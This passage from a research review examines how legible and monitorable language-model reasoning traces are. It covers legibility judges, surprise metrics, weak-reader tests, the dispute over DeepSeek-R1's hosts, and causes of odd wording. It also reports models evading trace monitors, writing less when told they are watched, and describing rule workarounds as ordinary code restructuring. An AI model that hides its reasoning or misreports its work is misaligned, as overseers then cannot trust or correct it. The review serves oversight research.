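A more direct approach is to ask a capable model how readable a trace is. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a model give each trace two grades from 0 to 4. The legibility grade measures whether an ordinary person could follow the text, and the coverage grade measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. They grade only traces that led to correct answers on hard problems, where a model probably needs its trace to solve them.

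Grading legibility and coverage separately is useful because the two can differ. The instructions for graders use the example of an English question about the longest side of a right triangle with shorter sides 3 and 4. A complete solution in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a trace consisting only of "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage.

Emmons and colleagues checked the judge by damaging good traces, for example by encoding them, translating them into an invented language or rewriting them to imitate the odd style that earlier research had found in o3. Legibility fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%. On undamaged traces from five models, legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

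Scores so close to the maximum leave little room to see differences between models. The judge clearly detects severe damage, but a developer wants to detect changes early. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *CLORE*, instead had three models estimate the percentage of each trace that was illegible or irrelevant. This leaves more room for differences to show but combines two quite different faults. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* used Grok 4 Fast as its judge.

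People may also disagree with the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility in Emmons and colleagues' evaluation. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed four groups of 25 people either R1's traces, summaries of them, explanations of them, or simple traces generated by a program. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, people rated R1's traces 3.46 out of 5, the summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. They also found R1's traces by far the most mentally demanding.

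The two results don't quite contradict each other, because the questions were different and a trace can be clear sentence by sentence but exhausting as a whole. Still, a judging model doesn't get tired, and Zhu and colleagues' work on compressed text shows that a model can read text that people struggle with. The traces most useful for training models also aren't always the easiest for people to read. When Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on each kind of trace, three learned most from R1's.

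### Surprise and distance from the base model

Surprise is cheaper to measure than a judge's opinion and doesn't depend on the wording of a rubric. Give the trace to a reference model $q$ and average how unexpected it finds each token $t_i$:

$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

$S$ is measured in bits per token, and perplexity is $2^S$. $S$ is close to the swapped version of the divergence above, because it depends on what the model writes rather than on what it leaves out. A model that always wrote the same clear solution would therefore get a low score.

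The two ways of measuring can give opposite results during a single training run. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked models through reinforcement learning and found that their responses became less and less surprising to the base model. At the same time, the trained model became less likely to produce the base model's own varied solutions, correct or not. If the base model stands in for human language, surprise would show the traces becoming more ordinary, while Sullivan and Koller's measure would show increasing drift. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was already likely to produce the responses of its reinforcement-trained version.

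Average surprise per token can hide odd words. If a trace has 1,000 tokens with a surprise of 1 bit each, replacing one with a "vantage" that has a surprise of 15 bits raises the average to only 1.014 bits. Looking at the highest peaks and reading the text around them works better. However, a language model's predictions quickly adapt to the preceding text. By the fourth "vantage", the model may assign a fairly high probability to a fifth, and in a long repetitive loop the surprise can fall almost to zero.

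Surprise also doesn't measure whether words keep their meaning. Researchers ran into this problem when they trained models to communicate with one another. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) rewarded messages that a language model scored as likely English. The wording drifted less, but the messages still didn't reliably mean what they would mean in English. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used the probability of a message under a language model as one measure of drift and treated changes of meaning separately.

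A related method compares the base and trained models' predictions at each position in a trace. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence for two reinforcement-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. The predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning changed the predictions at many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

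When Meng and colleagues let the more lightly changed version choose fewer than 4% of the tokens in the base model's responses, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 8% to about 25%, matching the trained version. The method is good for finding where training has changed a model's choices, but those choices needn't look odd. For example, "the" was among the most frequent words at strongly changed positions, though most of its uses hardly changed.

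### Traces for weaker readers

If a cheap model will monitor an expensive one, it makes sense to test whether cheap models can follow the expensive model's reasoning traces. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested this with about 84,000 traces from 12 open-weight models, covering competition mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B.

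Each reader saw the question and the first part of a trace, then tried to finish the problem. Unlike in Sullivan and Koller's test, a reader had to get the correct answer, and the researchers used only traces that had led to one. Their main measure is the reader's average accuracy over all the points where they cut the traces. A reader who is right 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time at four evenly spaced cuts scores 50%.

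A trace could get a high score by stating the answer in its first line, so there is a companion measure of how evenly the help is spread. Write $h(x)$ for the share of traces in which the reader first gets the right answer at cut $x$, and $|X|$ for the number of cuts. Evenness is then

$$\frac{-\sum_x h(x)\log h(x)}{\log |X|}$$

This measure is 0 if the reader always first succeeds at the same cut, and 1 if first successes are spread evenly over all the cuts. The table gives the ranks of five of the 12 models, where a rank of 1 means the shortest, most helpful or most even.

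| Model | Accuracy | Brevity | Help to weak readers | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 | 8 | 1 |

The most accurate model was the second least helpful. Long traces generally helped more, but length didn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed similar after the researchers adjusted for length. The ranking also stayed similar when they left out every partial trace that already contained the answer.

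GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage with Emmons and colleagues' judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can fill in many steps that a model with 1 billion parameters can't. Emmons and colleagues warn that the judge's ability determines which steps it rates as safe to skip.

In mathematics, models whose traces were more helpful to weak readers were also easier to monitor. The researchers inserted errors into traces and asked weak models, acting as monitors, to flag the wrong ones. Across the models that wrote the traces, helpfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the monitor's precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong), and 0.84 after adjusting for length. On the science questions, the correlation disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because a weak monitor doesn't know enough science to check the facts, even when a trace presents them clearly.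 The study didn't test human readers, and its results on finding errors may not carry over to noticing deception.

### A dense trace and an empty one

Two invented traces show how these measures can fail. Ana buys 4 pens at $3 each and 2 notebooks at $5 each, and pays with a $50 note. How much change does she get? A dense but correct trace might be:

> 4p=12, 2n=10, tot 22, chg 28

A fluent but empty one might be:

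> The answer should be $28. Let me think this through carefully. I need to look at what Ana bought and compare the cost with what she paid. Having considered each of these points, I am confident in this result.

Here is what we would expect from each measure.

| Measure | Dense trace | Empty trace |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grade for legibility | Loses marks for abbreviations | Full marks |
| Judge's grade for coverage | High | Very low |
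| Surprise | High | Low |
| Guessing the answer, question hidden | Poor | Excellent |
| Solving the problem, question shown | Good once the total appears | Excellent from the first sentence |

The trace that contains the reasoning clearly scores better only on coverage. When the question is hidden, the dense trace fails because it never mentions the $50, an omission unrelated to its style. A reader who gets as far as "chg" can't work out the rest without that figure. The empty trace succeeds because it states the answer.

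Showing the reader the question and removing every mention of the answer from the trace would correct both mistakes. The reader could still use the dense trace to reach the total of 22, but would get no help from the empty one. This wouldn't help detect a word whose meaning has shifted, such as o3's "scoreboard". A judge would rate "the scoreboard may penalise this" as clear, a reference model would not assign it an unusually low probability, and the sentence contains no final answer for a reader to guess.

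## Comparing checkpoints and models without being misled

A sound measure can still give a misleading comparison. If a judge rates a model's traces at 90 for legibility at one checkpoint and 70 at a later one, the drop may be due to training changing the model's language, or to differences in the prompts, the sampling settings or the number of loops. Comparing models from different companies is harder, because outsiders rarely know how a company trained its model or whether the server they use runs it properly.

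### Tracking a single training run

The developer first chooses a few hundred prompts and gives the same ones to every checkpoint. The prompts should cover several kinds of task, including long programming jobs in which the model uses tools. According to Meta's report on CWM, an open-weight model for programming research, gibberish usually earns lower rewards, so it becomes rarer at the start of reinforcement learning. It can become more common later, when training reinforces successful attempts that contained gibberish, and Meta saw this especially in long programming jobs with tool use.

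Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could hide both the fall and the rise. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar turning point in how much a monitor can learn from traces. They trained two small models for 800 steps on various kinds of tasks and gave the checkpoints the same tests. Most tests slipped a hint into a question, and a monitor had to tell from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it cleared. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04. Training on following instructions raised it by 0.17 in the first 300 steps, then by another 0.03.

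The early gains are probably slightly overstated, because Xiong and colleagues took the largest improvement seen at any checkpoint in the first 300 steps. If training had no effect and each score had a random error of about 0.02, the best of ten checkpoints would still look about 0.03 better than the true value.

The sampling settings have to stay the same too, above all the temperature, which controls how often the sampling procedure picks unlikely tokens. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, a temperature of $T$ changes it to

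$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 1.5, a token that was 10,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes only about 460 times less likely. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, so sampling will sometimes pick one. Two identical checkpoints would therefore seem to differ if the developer sampled one at 1 and the other at 1.5.

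Loops need to be counted separately because they can inflate the counts of individual words. A simple program can find any sequence of words that occurs at least three times in a row, record it as a loop, and delete every copy but the first before calculating anything else. When the blogger nostalgebraist asked o3 to decipher a string of its own odd words, o3 wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times in its trace. The phrase contains "vantage" twice, so the loop adds 28 to that word's count before the extra copies are deleted and two afterward.

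The developer calculates several measures on the cleaned text and keeps them separate: words over-represented relative to the first checkpoint, the share of function words, the share of words in another language, a judge's legibility score, and how well a weaker model can use the trace. Different combinations point to different changes. If only the share of function words falls, the grammar is probably getting more clipped. If the weaker model starts to fail and the other measures stay the same, the developer should look for words that have changed meaning or steps that are missing.

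People should also read a random sample of traces without knowing which checkpoint each came from. If 5% of traces are garbled, a sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. If only one in a thousand is garbled, readers need about 3,000 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing one. They should therefore also read the traces with the most extreme scores, but keep them separate from the random sample so that nobody mistakes them for typical traces.

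The last step is deciding how large a change should raise an alarm. Training runs that differ only in their random seed end up with somewhat different wording, so the threshold should depend on how much they vary. Suppose function words make up 40, 41, 42, 43 and 44% of the traces in five such runs after 500 steps. The standard deviation, $s$, is 1.6 percentage points. For a new run with a share of $x$, the developer could raise an alarm when

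$$x_0 - x > t\,s$$

Here $x_0$ is the share at the starting checkpoint, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only five runs. For a 1% chance of a false alarm, $t$ is 3.75. With a starting share of 44%, the alarm goes off if a later checkpoint's share is below about 38%.

Measuring from the average of the five runs would hide any drift they have in common. If all five dropped the same words, a sixth run that also dropped them would look normal.

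A developer who checks six measures at 20 checkpoints makes 120 comparisons, and with a 1% false alarm rate for each, can expect about one false alarm per run. Waiting for a second alarm at the next checkpoint rules out those caused by one unlucky sample. The bigger difficulty is that hardly anyone can afford to repeat a leading model's training five times. Developers could estimate $s$ from smaller models trained in the same way, though those runs may vary more or less than the large model's would.

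### Attempts to produce strange traces on purpose

The LessWrong experiments that used Grok 4 Fast as a judge show how much the details of training matter. The researchers took two small models (1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. They varied the pressure during reinforcement learning and had the judge rate the traces' readability from 0 to 100.

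Temperature had the clearest effect. The researchers trained the smaller model on GSM8K at a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for spreading its probability over many tokens. Strange tokens gradually accumulated in several runs, while accuracy held steady or rose. "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and the Chinese 护身 ("protect the body") recurred across runs. With the temperature at 1.3, or without the bonus, the researchers saw little or nothing odd.

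On a larger set of about 64,000 problems, the model trained at a high temperature picked up nonsense words without the bonus, and it kept using some of them when the researchers sampled it at a temperature of 1. But the judge rated its wrong answers as more readable than those of a model trained at a temperature of 1 throughout. The researchers weren't sure why, but they suggest that the model may have learned to concentrate its probability on fewer tokens to cope with the high temperature, which would make its output unusually readable at a lower one. If so, a single test at a temperature of 1 can understate the effects of high-temperature training.

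The second pressure involved the divergence from the starting model. Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward to keep a model close to where it began:

$$R = r - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

The researchers tried values of $\beta$ from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative value rewards divergence, and the models often got this reward by solving the problem in ordinary English and then adding hundreds of punctuation marks or random tokens. With a $\beta$ of −0.05 and a temperature of 0.3, the traces often stayed readable through two passes over the training problems. A divergence score would rate the traces with junk at the end as extremely strange, even though their reasoning is easy to follow.

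In the length-budget experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model earned one point for a correct answer and lost 0.002 points for every token by which it missed a target length. After 8,000 examples with targets of 10 or 500 tokens, it used about 270 tokens when the target was 10, losing about half a point each time. It still got 86.5% of those problems right, compared with 88.8% when the target was 500. In a longer run with a target of 50, it learned to write exactly 50 tokens but largely stopped doing useful work in them. A gentler version, which didn't penalize misses of up to 50 tokens and lowered the target gradually, produced responses of about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the text was generally still legible.

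The pressure to be brief therefore made these models worse at mathematics without making their reasoning cryptic. A commenter on the experiments got gibberish by pushing a model to write longer traces. He had trained Qwen3-4B on prediction-market questions, found its traces shrinking because the questions were too hard for it, and added a penalty for straying from a target length. The traces were ordinary with a target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, odd with a target of 1,000, and complete gibberish with a target of about 1,600, which was roughly their original length. He had deleted the logs, so this is an anecdote, but it fits the simple explanation that a model with no useful reasoning to add fills the required length with text that does no harm.

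### Later training and inherited habits

Developers usually train a model further after reinforcement learning for capabilities, and the finished model may write quite differently. The early research on o3's odd vocabulary described the model after safety training. OpenAI has since released a few traces from before safety training. These already contain the odd words and shifted meanings, but Schoen says repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" are far rarer in them.

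The safety training included supervised fine-tuning on traces, part of a method called deliberative alignment that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. Schoen thinks this fine-tuning made the loops more common. This surprised him because he had understood from OpenAI's papers that safety training hardly affected legibility. Anyone who could examine only the finished o3 would have attributed the loops, as well as the vocabulary, to outcome-based reinforcement learning.

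Later training can also tidy up a model's traces. Alibaba's Qwen3 went through two rounds of fine-tuning on clean traces, according to Jozdien, the researcher behind *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, who treats it as a special case for that reason. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a stage designed to undo damage. It rewards a trace $Z$ for being informative about the model's own output $Y$, given the prompt $X$. The standard measure of this is mutual information:

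$$I(Z; Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$$

The first term is how uncertain we are about the output when we know only the prompt, and the second is how uncertain we remain after also reading the trace. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, in one case because of compression, and monitoring improved for all three. A clear trace from a finished model is therefore weak evidence about what its reinforcement learning did.

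A model may also inherit habits from its predecessor. Developers often fine-tune a new model on its predecessor's traces before reinforcement learning begins, so it starts out with the predecessor's style, whether clear or strange. If GPT-5 calls AI safety tests "Redwood", as o3 did, GPT-5's own reinforcement learning may have had little to do with it. The two models then aren't independent cases of drift, which is why 1a3orn treats all the evidence from o3 and the GPT-5 family as one case. A developer can separate the two influences by testing the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, because any habits already present came from the fine-tuning examples.

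### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1's hosts

Until 2026, the main evidence of garbled traces outside OpenAI came from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Jozdien tested 14 models on GPQA questions and had GPT-4o grade the legibility of their traces. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, another Chinese reasoning model, often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces before giving a coherent answer. The Claude models' traces were much easier to read.

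Nostalgebraist doubted the result for R1, which he had used a great deal and nearly always found readable. Many companies host R1 because its weights are open, and he said it was easy to configure a server badly. The model then produces what he calls "token soup", words that look almost as if they were drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. Jozdien's examples looked like that to him. o3's odd words, by contrast, come from a small set that keeps recurring.

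Jozdien replied that some hosts had returned readable traces, but they were marked as serving a quantized version of R1, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. On his account, the readable traces came from a version of R1 degraded by quantization. When he excluded those hosts, he still found illegible traces.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) reran Jozdien's code with a different host. Both runs used 100 questions with three attempts at each, and both hosts apparently used the same 8-bit format, so quantization is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

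| | Original run (Targon) | New run (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility (higher is worse) | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The accuracy figures matter most. If Novita had been running a damaged R1, we would expect it to give more wrong answers than Targon, but it gave fewer. On the questions where Targon's original traces were most illegible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. That gap probably overstates the difference between the two providers, because the questions were chosen for how illegible Targon's traces were. The overall accuracy figures don't have this selection bias.

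Jozdien found the new run convincing and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper didn't support some of its conclusions. He said he should have tested how well R1 performed at each host instead of relying on the labels. He thought the Qwen results were less sensitive to the host, but he wasn't confident. Nostalgebraist couldn't use an official DeepSeek server as a standard because the company no longer offers R1, and his post doesn't repeat the test for R1-Zero or QwQ.

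Faulty hosting might also explain the paper's finding that harder questions led to less legible traces. Harder questions usually need longer traces, which give a server more chances to go wrong. If a trace had a 2% chance of breaking down in every 1,000 tokens, about 4% of 2,000-token traces would be garbled and about 26% of 15,000-token ones, even if difficulty had no effect on how the model wrote.

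A coherent final answer doesn't prove that a server is working, because the traces from Targon also led to coherent answers. It is safer to run a test with known answers on several hosts and use the host that scores best.

### Is drift the default?

Schoen thinks that outcome-based reinforcement learning changes the meanings of words unless a developer acts to prevent it. He isn't claiming that all models fall into loops. As evidence he cites o3, as well as the gibberish in Meta's CWM and the hard-to-read traces of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. When another company's traces look like polished English, he suspects that the company put training pressure on them, perhaps unintentionally.

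Nostalgebraist considers o3's reasoning traces the outlier. He has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families, and says they are all much closer to ordinary English, even those from models more capable than o3. On the same chemistry question, R1 wrote doubtful but ordinary sentences about whether a carbon atom could carry both fluorine and a hydroxyl group, while o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted". That excerpt comes from the finished o3, but he also finds o3's traces from before safety training stranger than those of any other model, including R1-Zero.

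His main objection is that no trace from any model could count against Schoen's claim. Schoen treats strange traces as evidence of drift, but when traces are clear, he says the developer may have trained them to be clear, which outsiders usually can't check. OpenAI did train o3's traces directly during safety training, and they became harder to read, so we can't assume that pressure on traces produces good English. Schoen answered that fine-tuning on example traces and rewarding traces for looking good are different kinds of pressure. He added that models with unknown training shouldn't count as evidence for either side. That is fair, but it excludes most of the models that might have tested his view.

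Claude is the most disputed case because Anthropic has disclosed something about its training. According to nostalgebraist, the company said it had supervised traces directly during reinforcement learning but stopped with Claude 4.5. It still fine-tuned the newer models on traces from earlier ones before reinforcement learning. The newer models' traces were no harder to read, and nostalgebraist first took this as support for his view that the outcome depends largely on how a model writes when reinforcement learning starts.

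It then emerged that Anthropic had accidentally shown traces to the grader in some training episodes for several recent models. Schoen concluded that every Claude model had probably had significant training on its traces. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the grader had no instructions about what to do with the traces, so nobody knows how much pressure this created. Claude's traces could be readable because of the inherited examples, the accidental exposure or neither, so their readability doesn't settle the matter for either side.

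1a3orn counted only two independent pieces of evidence for really strange traces, Jozdien's paper and OpenAI's models. Jozdien's paper is now much weaker evidence than it was. The count leaves out CWM and R1-Zero, but the reports on both describe the problem only briefly.

Training runs with known settings are better evidence than finished products, and the small runs support nostalgebraist's view that the starting point and the settings matter a lot. In the LessWrong experiments, models that started from R1's readable style mostly kept it at ordinary temperatures. Sullivan and Koller's results also differed between starting models. However, none of these runs used nearly as much reinforcement learning as o3, and Schoen's claim is about training at that scale. A fair test would require training at least two different starting models for a long time, with no pressure of any kind on their traces,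 and publishing the checkpoints.

### Comparing models that write less

Newer models create a different problem for comparisons, because they can do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's November 2026 study, which Inc. Russia says covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, found that better text prediction in the base model and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without a written trace. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of how hard a model is to monitor. In some tests, according to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading monitors.

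draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better prediction leads to better reasoning without a trace, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer passes its work through the same layers more than once, so it can do more steps of computation for each token it writes.

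OpenAI's system card for Astra gives two figures that show how fast this is changing. The first comes from a test in which the model solves a problem while following an instruction about its trace, such as avoiding certain words. The second, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the length of mathematics problem, in human working time, that a model can solve without a trace.

| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
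|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that followed the instruction (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of problem solved without a trace | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Astra's control over its traces grew during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the traces. That statement doesn't cover fine-tuning on traces from older models, so it leaves open how much of Astra's style comes from those models.

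An example in the system card shows how a model's control over its traces can distort a comparison of wording. OpenAI gave all three models a physics problem and told them to alternate capital and small letters in their traces. GPT-5.5 began, "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction", and never managed the capitals. Sol soon stopped writing sentences and used mostly symbols. Astra alternated its letters as instructed and wrote nearly complete sentences with most function words included. On this problem, a measure of clipped grammar would rate Astra closest to ordinary English, but the result would mostly reflect how each model handled the instruction.

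In another example, Astra was told to think about something other than the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. A judge would give that trace the highest score for legibility.

Astra's wording can be misleading even without any such instruction. On impossible coding tasks, it often described its workarounds to the rules as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly described its own workarounds as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment. The words are common and keep their usual meanings, so none of the measures of odd vocabulary would detect the difference.

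Empty traces distort the averages as well. Suppose a model uses "vantage" 200 times per million words on 700 easy tasks and 600 times per million on 300 hard ones, and its traces are all equally long. Its overall rate is 320 per million. If its successor writes nothing on the easy tasks and the same traces as before on the hard ones, the rate rises to 600, although the vocabulary hasn't changed. The rate of a word that is more common on easy tasks could fall for the same reason.

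A comparison of two models should therefore report how often each leaves its trace empty, and compare wording only on tasks where both wrote traces of similar length. Prompts can also affect how much a model writes. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and mentioned that a monitor was reading its traces, the model wrote much less, and some successful attacks came with no trace. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this later model evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

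The best tasks for studying wording are those that a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI built such a test from mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and asked the model to solve them secretly while it worked on a programming job. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read its traces and actions caught it every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. On problems like these, the trace still contains reasoning whose wording we can measure. However, Astra's successors may be able to solve the same problems without writing out their reasoning.

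## Why odd words appear: the explanations and what each predicts

The competing views about drift assume different reasons why a model starts using a word like "vantage". In October 2025, 1a3orn listed six possible causes: a more efficient language, by-products of training, filler that clears the context, natural drift, conflicting habits and deliberate concealment. Several of these could apply to the same model. His later work on DeepSeek V3.2 suggests a seventh, imitation of the hurried notes that people write. Some odd text has nothing to do with training. The R1 traces in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, for example, became readable when a different company hosted the model.

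1a3orn sorts the causes by whether the odd wording is useful to the model and whether it is part of the reasoning. A more efficient language would be both. Filler could be useful without being reasoning, as a walk can help someone stuck on a problem. He thinks most speculation has focused on useful reasoning and neglected the other combinations. He includes deliberate concealment for completeness but finds it unlikely, partly because "marinade" was more over-represented in o3's traces on science puzzles (8,344 times its normal frequency) than on alignment tests (6,943 times).

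### A more efficient language

Hard problems take a lot of reasoning, and tokens are limited. A word that stands for a whole phrase leaves room for more reasoning, and training reinforces wording that leads to more correct answers. Over a long training run, a model should therefore develop its own vocabulary. "Watchers" could be an early step. One word takes on a slightly narrower sense, others follow, and their meanings move further from ordinary English until an outsider can't understand them.

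Sullivan and Koller cite a similar result from 2018. Mordatch and Abbeel trained groups of simple agents that started with no language, and rewards for reaching goals were enough to make them invent a code whose symbols combined somewhat like words. But those agents had to communicate with one another, and they didn't already know English.

A commenter on the typology argued that a model could also hide extra information in ordinary English. A plan can be called firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart, and a free choice among these eight adjectives can carry three bits. 1a3orn replied that these choices already carry information, since a plan can be reasonable without being robust. A model that used the adjectives as a code would lose the distinctions they normally make.

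Writing "disclaim" ten times in a row seems inefficient, and DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations often saved no tokens. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jozdien ran a more direct test, taking 100 answers from QwQ to each question and checking whether the legibility of a trace correlated with the correctness of its answer. The correlation averaged 0.061, which would account for less than 0.4% of the variation in correctness. If the illegible text were a better language than English, less legible traces should have led to correct answers more often.

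This explanation could still hold for words like "watchers". The model that graded legibility would probably rate "the watchers might check" as perfectly clear, so Jozdien's correlation is little evidence about familiar words with new meanings.

### By-products of training

An athlete who wins two big games in red socks may keep wearing them, even though the socks didn't help. 1a3orn thinks reinforcement learning is even more prone to this mistake, because the athlete can at least think about what caused the wins.

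The details depend on how training divides the credit for a correct answer. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and the training program compares their rewards. As *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) sets out, an attempt with reward $R_i$ gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

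Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and every token in a wrong attempt gets about −0.58. According to *DRACO* (2026), positive credit makes a token more likely in its context, negative credit makes it less likely, and zero credit leaves its probability unchanged. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if an attempt succeeds because of one good step in the middle, training reinforces the irrelevant preamble and filler as much as that step.

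So if one of the two correct attempts contains a stray "vantage", the word gets a credit of +1.73, the same as the step that solved the problem. The credit is larger when fewer attempts succeed.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Credit for each token in a correct attempt | Credit for each token in a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
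| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Many accounts of by-products stop there, but the argument isn't finished. If "vantage" has nothing to do with success, it is three times as likely to turn up in one of the six wrong attempts as in one of the two correct ones. Its average credit is

$$\tfrac{2}{8}(1.73) + \tfrac{6}{8}(-0.58) \approx 0$$

The credits cancel in every row of the table, so a useless word gains nothing on average. The explanation needs another factor to account for the word's spread.

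Odd words may become common by chance. Suppose 10,000 useless words each appear in 100 attempts, always in groups of eight attempts where two are correct. Each word would appear in 25 correct attempts on average, but about 27 of the words would appear in at least 38, giving each of them a total credit of 30 or more. Training would make those words more common, and a second run would probably favour different ones.

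The starting model can also affect which odd words appear. Many training programs limit the rise in a token's probability in one update to a fixed percentage of its current value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 0.1% can rise only to 0.12%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes this as a bias towards tokens that are already likely. The bias could reinforce an odd word that the starting model already uses often, but it does little for a very rare one.

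Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for real rewards. Some researchers have used this bias to explain the result, suggesting that the limit amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. But the model may also have seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers argue that the bias is too small to matter and that the strength of the starting model explains the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes it as unresolved. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, so the effect depended heavily on the starting model.

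The other possibility is that the word is linked to good attempts, as in 1a3orn's example of a stumble next to good reasoning. The next time the model reasons this way, it repeats the stumble.

A word that does nothing can become more common because it tends to appear alongside a good method, but only up to a point. Suppose "vantage" appears in half of the attempts that use a good method and a quarter of those that don't. If training raises the share of attempts that use the method from 25% to 75%, the share containing "vantage" rises from 31% to 44%. It can't pass 50% this way. To go higher, the model would have to write "vantage" more often when it uses the method, and training doesn't favor that, because attempts that use the method without the word get the same reward. This kind of link could make an occasional word more common, but a 60,000-fold excess would need chance, a strong habit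 in the starting model, or some benefit from the word.

### Vestigial reasoning

An odd word might also be left over from earlier in training. Caleb Biddulph, in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, compares parts of a reasoning trace to vestigial organs, which remain in an animal after they have lost their function. Text may become common because it helps the model or because it happens to appear in successful attempts. The model may later learn to reach the answer without it. After that, attempts with and without the text earn the same reward, so training doesn't push the model to drop it.

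Biddulph's main example is an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who trained a model to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, the model followed the rule 99.5% of the time but often wrote about other things in its traces. At Biddulph's request, Arditi made the trained model answer without writing a trace. It still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning.

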